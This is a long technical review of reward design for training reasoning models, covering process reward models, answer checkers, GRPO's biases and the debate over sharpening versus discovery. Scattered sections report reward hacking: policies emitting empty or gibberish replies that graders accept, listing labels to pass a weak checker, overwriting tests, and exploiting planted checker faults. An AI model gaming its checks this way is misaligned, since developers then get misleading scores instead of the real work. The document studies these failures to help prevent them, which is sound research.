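If 20 of 100 answers are right, the grader, with a false-positive rate of a = 0.69, accepts all 20 and about 55 of the 80 wrong ones, so about 27% of accepted answers are right. PRISM, the paper's retrained version of the Qwen grader, has a false-positive rate of 0.47 and would accept about 38 of the wrong answers, which raises the ceiling on accuracy among accepted answers to 35%. Sampling more answers can't raise either percentage.

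This calculation applies step-level error rates to whole answers, so it only illustrates the effect. A wrong answer may contain several bad steps, which gives the grader several chances to catch one. But the grader can also wrongly reject a step in a right answer. If it recognises each correct step 95% of the time, it would pass all the steps in a correct ten-step answer only about 60% of the time.

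*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that false negatives are much less serious than false positives because they only slow the search for a good answer, but this holds only if the grader never accepts a wrong one. Otherwise, rejecting right answers also lowers the ceiling, because wrong answers then make up more of those the grader accepts. PRISM rejects 12.7% of correct steps, compared with 4.3% for the original grader. With those rates included, the ceiling in the example rises from 26% to 32%, a smaller gain than the simple formula suggests.

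A small scoring error can have a large effect in training. For a reward r and a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each step by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a right step and a wrong one start out equally likely, and the grader gives the right step 0.8 and the wrong one 0.9. With β = 0.1, the wrong step becomes 2.7 times as likely as the right one. With β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Runs that omit the KL penalty limit the effect of such errors even less.

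### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A learned reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, so it may have preferences that did not come from its reward training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "love".

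The difference appeared again when Christian and colleagues trained their own graders from a Llama model and a Gemma model with the same data and settings, so the preference data didn't explain it. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In other runs, mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Graders built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma graders after that much training.

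This makes the worry about hidden preferences more plausible, because a PRM might inherit a bias towards certain notation or textbook methods in the same way. But Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers to questions about values, which have no right answer, so their results give a reason to look for this bias in graders of reasoning but don't show that it exists there. Step labels in mathematics would correct an inherited preference for a wrong step. They would be less effective against a preference between two valid methods, since both get the same label. Training pushes both methods' scores towards 1, but GRPO could magnify any small gap that remained.

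### DeepSeek's helpfulness grader

Guo and colleagues' reward-hacking curve for their helpfulness grader is also indirect evidence. Over about 700 training steps, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The chart covers success rates from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most eight percentage points.

The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training this grader on 66,000 pairs of responses, none of them to reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses in each pair four times, in random order, and the developers balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. During training, the grader scored only the final summary that the user would read, not the reasoning before it.

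Even with these precautions, training against the grader damaged a skill the grader didn't measure. This supports a general warning about learned rewards, but it is weak evidence about graders trained to find mistakes in mathematics. DeepSeek responded by limiting the grader's use. The final round of R1's training had 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used preference rewards.

### How well the repairs work

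Supporters of learned rewards can argue that these are fixable faults in particular graders and formulas, and the evidence is good for padding. When Gao and colleagues used Clip and Delta together, their small model reached 31.4% on MATH instead of collapsing to 11.2%. But the answer check alone had reached 30.6%, so the repaired step scores added only 0.8 points. A stronger 7-billion-parameter model went from 83.3% to 83.4%.

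Cheng and colleagues got better results with a PRM they trained on PRM800K. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model that started with an average of 39.5% on five tests. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum rule, the same PRM raised the average to 49.3% without any answer check. A model trained on the answer check alone reached 48.3% and needed about three times as many steps to match the PRM-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500.

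The best result, 53.3%, came from using the PRM on every problem and the answer check on a tenth of them. Most of this lead comes from one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. But the mixture also beat the answer check on two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the benefit is probably real.

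These scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't reflect what happened later. In every experiment that relied on the PRM alone, the policy eventually hacked it. In the 7-billion-parameter run, this began at step 270. The model learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything follows. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this, because a one-step solution has no worse step to lower its value.

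Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but only in combination with the minimum rule. With summed scores, the run still collapsed at step 25. DeepSeek's claim that process rewards inevitably lead to hacking fits the runs in which a fixed PRM was the only reward, but not those that combined the minimum rule with a small number of known answers. Updating the grader during training, as PRIME does, is another way to keep it from falling behind the policy.

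Repairing a reward can also create new weaknesses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit every component a developer adds to a reward. Cheng and colleagues ran into this when they changed how they calculated the average score subtracted from each step. The new calculation penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write one enormous step, which defeated the purpose of a step grader. Pan and colleagues treat biases in length, credit assignment and faithfulness as symptoms of one problem, namely that a measurable reward is only a stand-in for good reasoning. On that view, a better formula blocks one exploit without solving the underlying problem.

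Making the grader itself more accurate is harder. PRISM trains on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, and learns to score the right one higher. It treats later steps of a solution as wrong continuations from an earlier point, which increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. After training, the false-positive rate on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, so the grader still approves nearly half of the wrong steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether graders can find the first mistake in a solution, the overall score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

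A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM as the reward scored higher than one trained with the original grader on GSM8K (42.5% compared with 31.2%), slightly higher on MATH-500 (15.8% compared with 14.2%), and slightly lower on two other tests. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* doesn't report the model's score before training or a run that rewarded only correct final answers, so the results don't show whether either grader improved the model or worked better than an answer-only reward.

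PRISM's method of making extra pairs also teaches the grader to favour reasoning that shows its work in the expected order. In the paper's example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the final root before the intermediate simplifications, and PRISM learns to mark the root down for coming too early, even though it may be correct. The share of correct steps that PRISM rejects is also about three times as high as before. If a grader is biased against sound but unfamiliar reasoning, that bias will appear among its false negatives, so a repair that reduces over-crediting could make the bias worse.

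## Biases that remain when only right answers are rewarded

An answer check can also penalise sound but unfamiliar work if the program fails to recognise a right answer. Suppose a geometric solution ends in 2 sin 15° and an algebraic one in (√6 − √2)/2. The two are equal, but a checker that mostly compares text will accept only the form in its answer key. If all 16 answers in a group are right and the checker rejects only the geometric one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.87. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage would be the same if a learned grader gave the other 15 answers equal scores and scored this one 0.04 lower.

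The reward formula does not depend on how a model reaches its answer. However, the program that applies the formula, the algorithm that turns rewards into updates, and the questions that developers choose can each favour one way of answering over another.

### Right answers that the checker rejects

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often checkers reject right answers. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label them, after confirming that its labels closely matched those of human annotators. When three widely used rule-based checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But they rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset. One of them rejected 53% of the right answers to general science questions.

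Rejections were more common for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A checker that works well at the start of a run may therefore become less accurate as the model improves.

Whether a correct answer earns the reward also depends on the checker. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their value, then ran them through four common checkers. One accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and another only 53.8%.

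Training suffers modestly when a rule-based checker rejects right answers. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with such a checker, which raised its average on six maths tests from 41.0% to 55.0%. When a small language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected, the average reached 57.3%. Rechecking made training take about 26% longer, but the gap remained even when they gave both runs more computing power.

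Models can also learn to write what the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. So false negatives mostly affect how the model presents its answers. They affect its method when the method determines the form of the answer, as in the geometric example.

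### Wrong answers that pass

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but Xin found one that allowed an error proportional to the size of the answer. If the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted any whole number off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

Test suites for code make this kind of mistake more often, because they run a program on a limited number of inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a larger suite rejects, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests. These errors limit how much a developer can gain by sampling more programs, as a step grader's false positives do.

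A model games the tests when it learns to pass them without solving the problem, for example by handling only the cases they cover. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", that explained a set of labels. The checker tested only whether the rule gave each train the right label, so a list of the trains and their labels also passed. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often submitted such lists, while GPT-4o and other models without this training did not.

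Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that the training was responsible. But Gupta and Joshi report that when Helff and colleagues trained a model against the weak checker, its reward and its true performance diverged from about step 250. A checker designed to close the loophole kept the gap near zero. Although the weak checker didn't assess reasoning, training against it favoured listing over finding a rule because listing was an easier way to pass.

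#### When checker errors do damage

If errors strike at random, a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate ρ⁺ on average, and a right one earns 1 minus the false-negative rate ρ⁻. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which is 1 for a perfect checker. On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so J is about 0.90. A language model used as the checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which gives about 0.50.

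Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed at 30%. (Some Qwen models improve even with entirely random rewards, which probably has more to do with the base model than with the reward.)

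False positives that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes arithmetic training with faults planted in the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the word "python" triggered a false positive, and levelled off at 64.3% when opening with "Certainly" triggered one. A fault that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from it.

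*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts of false positives: either training is robust to them and any hacking comes from the base model, or training amplifies the hacking. Both can be right, depending on whether the model can find and repeat the error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a harmless case, in which natural gaps in the MBPP tests raised the training reward by about 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on separate problems. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps.

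In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the models could overwrite the tests. Two of eight learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stopped improving. Researchers then fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests. Two of the six began doing the same within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. A few bad examples can introduce a behavior that the reward then strengthens.

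A developer can't use the training reward to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training doesn't help, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers independently.

Using a language model to catch false negatives can create false positives. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for this job, and it became better at classifying a fixed set of answers. During reinforcement learning, though, the policy learned after about 450 iterations to submit a single "{" or long gibberish, which the checker accepted. Another trained checker, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, gave average rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout its run.

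### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response to this kind of grader, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

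"Why Language Models Hallucinate" mainly criticizes benchmarks. Of the ten popular ones it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Answer-only training also gives no credit for it. Suppose a group of 16 answers to an obscure question contains one lucky guess, ten wrong guesses and five admissions of ignorance. GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +3.87 and the admissions −0.26, the same as the wrong guesses. If no guess is right, all the advantages are 0. An admission of ignorance can therefore get a negative advantage but never a positive one.

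Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses common. R1-Zero's science questions had four to eight options each, according to Guo and colleagues, so a blind guess would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

For benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

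p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point and the 10% guess earns −0.8.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error of the stated confidence.

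| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

For an answer with a chance p of being right and a stated confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The best confidence to state is therefore p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward trains the model to label its guesses with its confidence rather than abstain, because a blank answer with 0% confidence earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated as 10%, earns 0.01 on average.

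Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, a common alternative penalty for miscalibration, can reward wrong answers because it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

They tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't know the answer. Accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the binary reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the binary one. On maths, the new reward reduced calibration error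 from 0.26 to 0.10.

The evidence that a binary reward leaves overconfidence uncorrected is stronger than the evidence that it causes overconfidence. The binary model's calibration error of 0.37 equals its error rate, as it would if the model always claimed to be certain. But the base model's calibration error was 0.53, so the binary reward improved calibration on the task it trained for, because the model became more accurate while remaining overconfident. On six other datasets, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, compared with 0.21 for the new reward. The binary model had never practised stating its confidence, so lack of practice may explain some of the difference.

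Either way, the repair needs no learned grader. It uses only the checker's verdict and a number that the model writes down.

### What the algorithm adds

Right answers can affect the model differently even when a checker gives each of them a reward of 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two biases in GRPO that don't come from the reward.

The first bias comes from dividing each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. In a group with four right answers out of 16, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 if the wrong answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, it favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger boost.

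*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and gives evidence that wrong answers contribute heavily to it. In its experiments, a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias could explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reflect. However, the version of GRPO that Guo and colleagues print in their supplement treats each answer as a whole and shows no division by length, so it's unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias.

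The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. Without this division, a group's update would scale with the square of the standard deviation. A question with one right answer out of 16 would then count for about a quarter as much as an evenly split one, instead of about half.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, its answers still grew longer while the reward was rising, but stopped growing once the reward levelled off. Its wrong answers to test questions were much shorter than with the original method, and accuracy did not drop.

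Even without the two divisions, using the group's average as the expected reward can introduce another bias. Gupta and Joshi cite *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) as finding that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard questions and overestimates them on easy ones. For example, if the model solves a question 5% of the time, groups with no right answers produce no update, and the remaining groups of 16 have an average success rate of about 9%. Right answers are compared with that higher average, so their advantage is underestimated.

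PPO, GRPO's predecessor, can instead favor shorter answers. Guo and colleagues explain that PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers accumulate a larger total penalty. If the penalty averaged 0.0002 per token, a 1,000-token solution would lose 0.2 and a 10,000-token solution would lose 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. GRPO avoids this effect by putting the KL penalty directly into the training objective. But Liu and colleagues found that five open-source implementations of PPO also divided the loss by answer length, although this division isn't in PPO's formula. The same binary reward can therefore encourage long or short reasoning depending on the training software.

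### Training that drops the reasoning

R1-Zero's format reward required the model to write its reasoning before its answer. *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) relaxed this rule by giving full format credit for reasoning followed by an answer, several alternating blocks of reasoning and answers, or an answer alone.

Every model ended up giving only an answer, rather than reasoning at length on hard problems and skipping the reasoning on easy ones, as expected. This usually hurt accuracy, and the strict rule did better than the flexible one in 21 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, for example, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 86.4% under the flexible rule and 94.6% under the strict one.

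An answer alone is the easiest format to get right, so a model can learn to collect the format reward that way before it learns how much reasoning helps. In a related test, models learned simple formats before complex ones even when the most complex format brought four times the reward. These models were fairly small, and a longer run on harder problems might have favoured reasoning more strongly. Still, the experiment suggests that R1-Zero's free-form reasoning depended partly on a rule that required it to write some reasoning.

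### Questions without a checkable answer

Before any of these biases can arise, a developer has to choose questions that a program can mark. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined large collections of real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the maths problems had a single numerical answer that rules could check. The figure was 45.4% in a collection covering at least 48 college subjects, including law, medicine and psychology.

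Selecting questions with checkable answers also affects which skills training strengthens. Converting a science question to multiple choice makes it easy to mark, but lets the model eliminate options instead of working out the answer. Leaving out proofs removes the problems in which the argument is the answer. A model might learn to explore freely within the remaining questions and still get little practice at building a complete argument or judging an open-ended case.

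Su and colleagues tried to widen the range by having a language model compare each response with an expert's reference answer. Two models agreed closely on these judgements, even outside mathematics. On the school maths problems, training with a 72-billion-parameter grader led to 62.7% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a binary reward from simple matching rules. The gain suggests that the rules discarded useful information, and it fits Guo and colleagues' view that a neural grader is safer when it has a right answer to compare against. But a reference answer doesn't make the grader safe, as the earlier case of the policy that submitted a single "{" shows.

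Binary rewards are therefore free of implicit bias only in a narrow sense. Among the answers that a checker accepts, they remove the direct preference for familiar methods that a learned grader might have. Most of the other biases aren't reasons to prefer a learned grader, though, since Liu and colleagues note that their analysis of GRPO applies to process rewards too. Developers can correct overconfidence and the length bias while keeping the answer check. Checker errors and the narrow choice of questions are harder to fix, because the usual remedy for both is a model that judges answers, which the policy may learn to fool.

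## Whether answer-only training finds new strategies or strengthens old ones

Guo and colleagues wanted R1-Zero to develop its own ways of reasoning, but its large gain on AIME doesn't show whether it did. The base model may already have used the successful methods occasionally, with training only making them more frequent. Researchers call this sharpening because training concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions.

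The freedom to explore that answer-only training gives a model is more valuable if training discovers new strategies than if it mostly strengthens those the base model learned from its training text. If training does discover new strategies, a grader that gives higher scores to familiar methods could do real harm by discouraging new ones.

Whether training has found a new strategy or strengthened an old one depends partly on what counts as new. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so no solution is strictly absent from the base model. But a solution that it would write once in a trillion attempts is practically absent. Researchers therefore test whether a model produces a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts.

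### Giving the base model more attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is about 92%. Suppose training raises the success rate to 60%. That greatly helps a user who asks once, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, because the base model could already usually find the answer within 256 attempts.

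Training can even lower the average pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The checker never penalises a right answer to B. But most groups of 16 attempts at B contain no right answer, so they produce no update. Meanwhile, the updates from A change the same parameters and may favour methods that don't work on B.

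*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after answer-only training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual problems.

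Less varied output explains only part of the trained model's shortfall. When Yue and colleagues made its sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model's output, it still fell behind the base model. They also tried six training algorithms with the same kind of reward, and the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points on their main test.

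A base model given many attempts might solve some problems by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve a problem within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and to five of six from AIME, leaving out a seventh AIME problem as ambiguous. These samples are small, but the programming results also suggest that guessing doesn't explain the base model's success, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

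Their other main argument is less convincing. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and found that the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as the most predictable of its own. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. But perplexity is an average over all the tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive token that the base model gave a one in 10,000 chance would raise perplexity by only about 1%. An otherwise routine solution could easily contain a new idea and still have low perplexity. The test also covered just two AIME problems.

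### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Nearly three-quarters of the usual gain therefore required no information about which answers were right.

They attribute this to clipping. GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same answers, and clipping stops these steps from pushing a token's probability further in the same direction once it passes a limit. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 10% when the model wrote the answer has limits of 8% and 12%. Above 12%, positive advantages no longer push the probability up, but negative ones still push it down. Below 8%, only the upward pushes remain. Random rewards push both ways equally often, so the pushes cancel out between the limits,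 and past either limit the probability tends to return. A token that starts at 90% has limits of 72% and 108%. Its probability can never reach 108%, so clipping can only produce a net push upward.

Likely tokens therefore become more likely, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often write code as part of their reasoning, without running it. With spurious rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. If writing code helps with MATH-500 problems, accuracy rises too. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often did not improve, presumably because they had no equally useful habit to strengthen.

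Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

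The starting model and the prompt also matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo 2 starting models changed by different amounts after training on identical answers with identical random rewards. Another test replaced the questions with random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem.

Some of the measured gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and several other papers with official or standardised scores for the same models and found discrepancies. If the reported starting score is too low, almost any training will seem to help. They suggest that a trained model should at least beat its starting model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

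Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5-Math model is poor evidence that training taught it new strategies. Many comparisons between rewards used similar models and tests, so their results are weaker evidence too. But the checker's verdicts do teach the model something. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark the model hadn't seen.

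### Longer training on less familiar problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that the tests behind the sharpening view stopped too early and used the wrong problems. Most runs lasted no more than a few hundred steps and concentrated on mathematics, on which base models have already been heavily trained. Liu and colleagues instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

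Long runs tend to make a model's answers too uniform, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. To prevent this, the developers raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 40%, so unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. They also used a KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related paper, reports that the model's score on Codeforces problems suddenly dropped when the developers continued their first run without replacing the reference model.

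Average scores on a single attempt rose by 15.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the starting model failed in all 256 attempts and the trained model succeeded every time. Liu and colleagues found the largest gains in pass@128 where the starting model was weakest. Where it was already strong, as in much of the mathematics, pass@128 barely changed or fell, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

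The *ProRL* result is harder to interpret because the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so it wasn't a true base model. The model also struggled with the format of the puzzles, so part of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. And the puzzle rewards could give partial credit, so *ProRL* doesn't test a purely binary reward.

NVIDIA then extended the training to more than 3,000 steps and reported in *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* that pass@k kept improving. Wu and colleagues tested both versions with far more attempts, up to 16,384 on some puzzles. (Four of the eight authors of *The Invisible Leash* had also worked on *ProRL*.) For each question, they recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither found a right answer:

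| Trained model | Parameters (billions) | Solved by both | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 | 1.5 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are luck, because a model can miss a question in one set of attempts and solve it in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

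Some of the apparent discoveries also disappeared when the models had more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per question. ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts on three other puzzles, one of which, boxnet, wasn't among its training tasks. These three are probably the best examples of discovery in a realistic model. Of the 48 questions that ProRL v2 newly solved, 39 were also outside mathematics.

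The losses in mathematics should be interpreted with some caution. Wu and colleagues report that the starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems when given 8,192 attempts at each, compared with 83.3% for ProRL v1. The difference is three questions out of 30, and a few lucky guesses could account for it, since even blind guessing would almost certainly solve any given AIME problem in that many attempts.

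### Building new solutions from familiar steps

Sharpening can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before, even if training only makes familiar steps more reliable. Suppose that training on ten-step problems raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 50% to 93%. On a twenty-step problem of the same kind, its chance of success on one attempt rises from about one in a million to 23%. Given 256 attempts, the trained model would almost always solve the problem at least once, while the base model almost never would.

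Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this kind of composition with small models (100 million parameters) that they trained from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. They first trained the models on artificial arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations, then used GRPO to train them on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as right only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

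On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the base model could still solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed, was much less effective. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real gains require training problems at the model's "edge of competence" and a task that pretraining has not covered too thoroughly.

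This would explain much of the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and *ProRL*. Standard maths problems resemble text that base models have seen many times, which leaves little to discover, while many logic puzzles are less familiar. Zhang and colleagues also point to 2025 studies by Yuan and others and by Sun and others, which found substantial gains on artificial tasks with little coverage in pretraining.

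The models still needed something to start from. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pretraining included a second type of story, such as a school instead of a zoo, and used only its simplest problems. When such problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new stories. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. (Whether skills transfer between whole fields is a separate matter.)

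*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a much simpler model. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a single layer and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. It receives a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S. It must name the last point on the chain that contains the starting point. If it starts at B, it writes one point after another until it writes D or S, and gets a reward of 1 for D and 0 for S.

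The paper's main results concern how a transformer can solve this task and what it learns:

- Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task for every chain length by answering immediately. It has to write intermediate steps.
- Several strategies can earn nearly the full reward. The model can go straight from B to C to D, or it can wander back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach D.
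- If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, training on the final answer leads the model to the direct route. Learning takes a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, and the model can then handle longer routes than those it practised.
- If such examples become too rare, the model's behaviour remains practically unchanged even after an exponentially long time.

Easy examples matter because they solve the credit assignment problem. One move from the end, a correct move succeeds immediately, so the reward clearly favours it. If the end is 50 moves away, one correct move followed by 49 random ones barely changes the chance of success.

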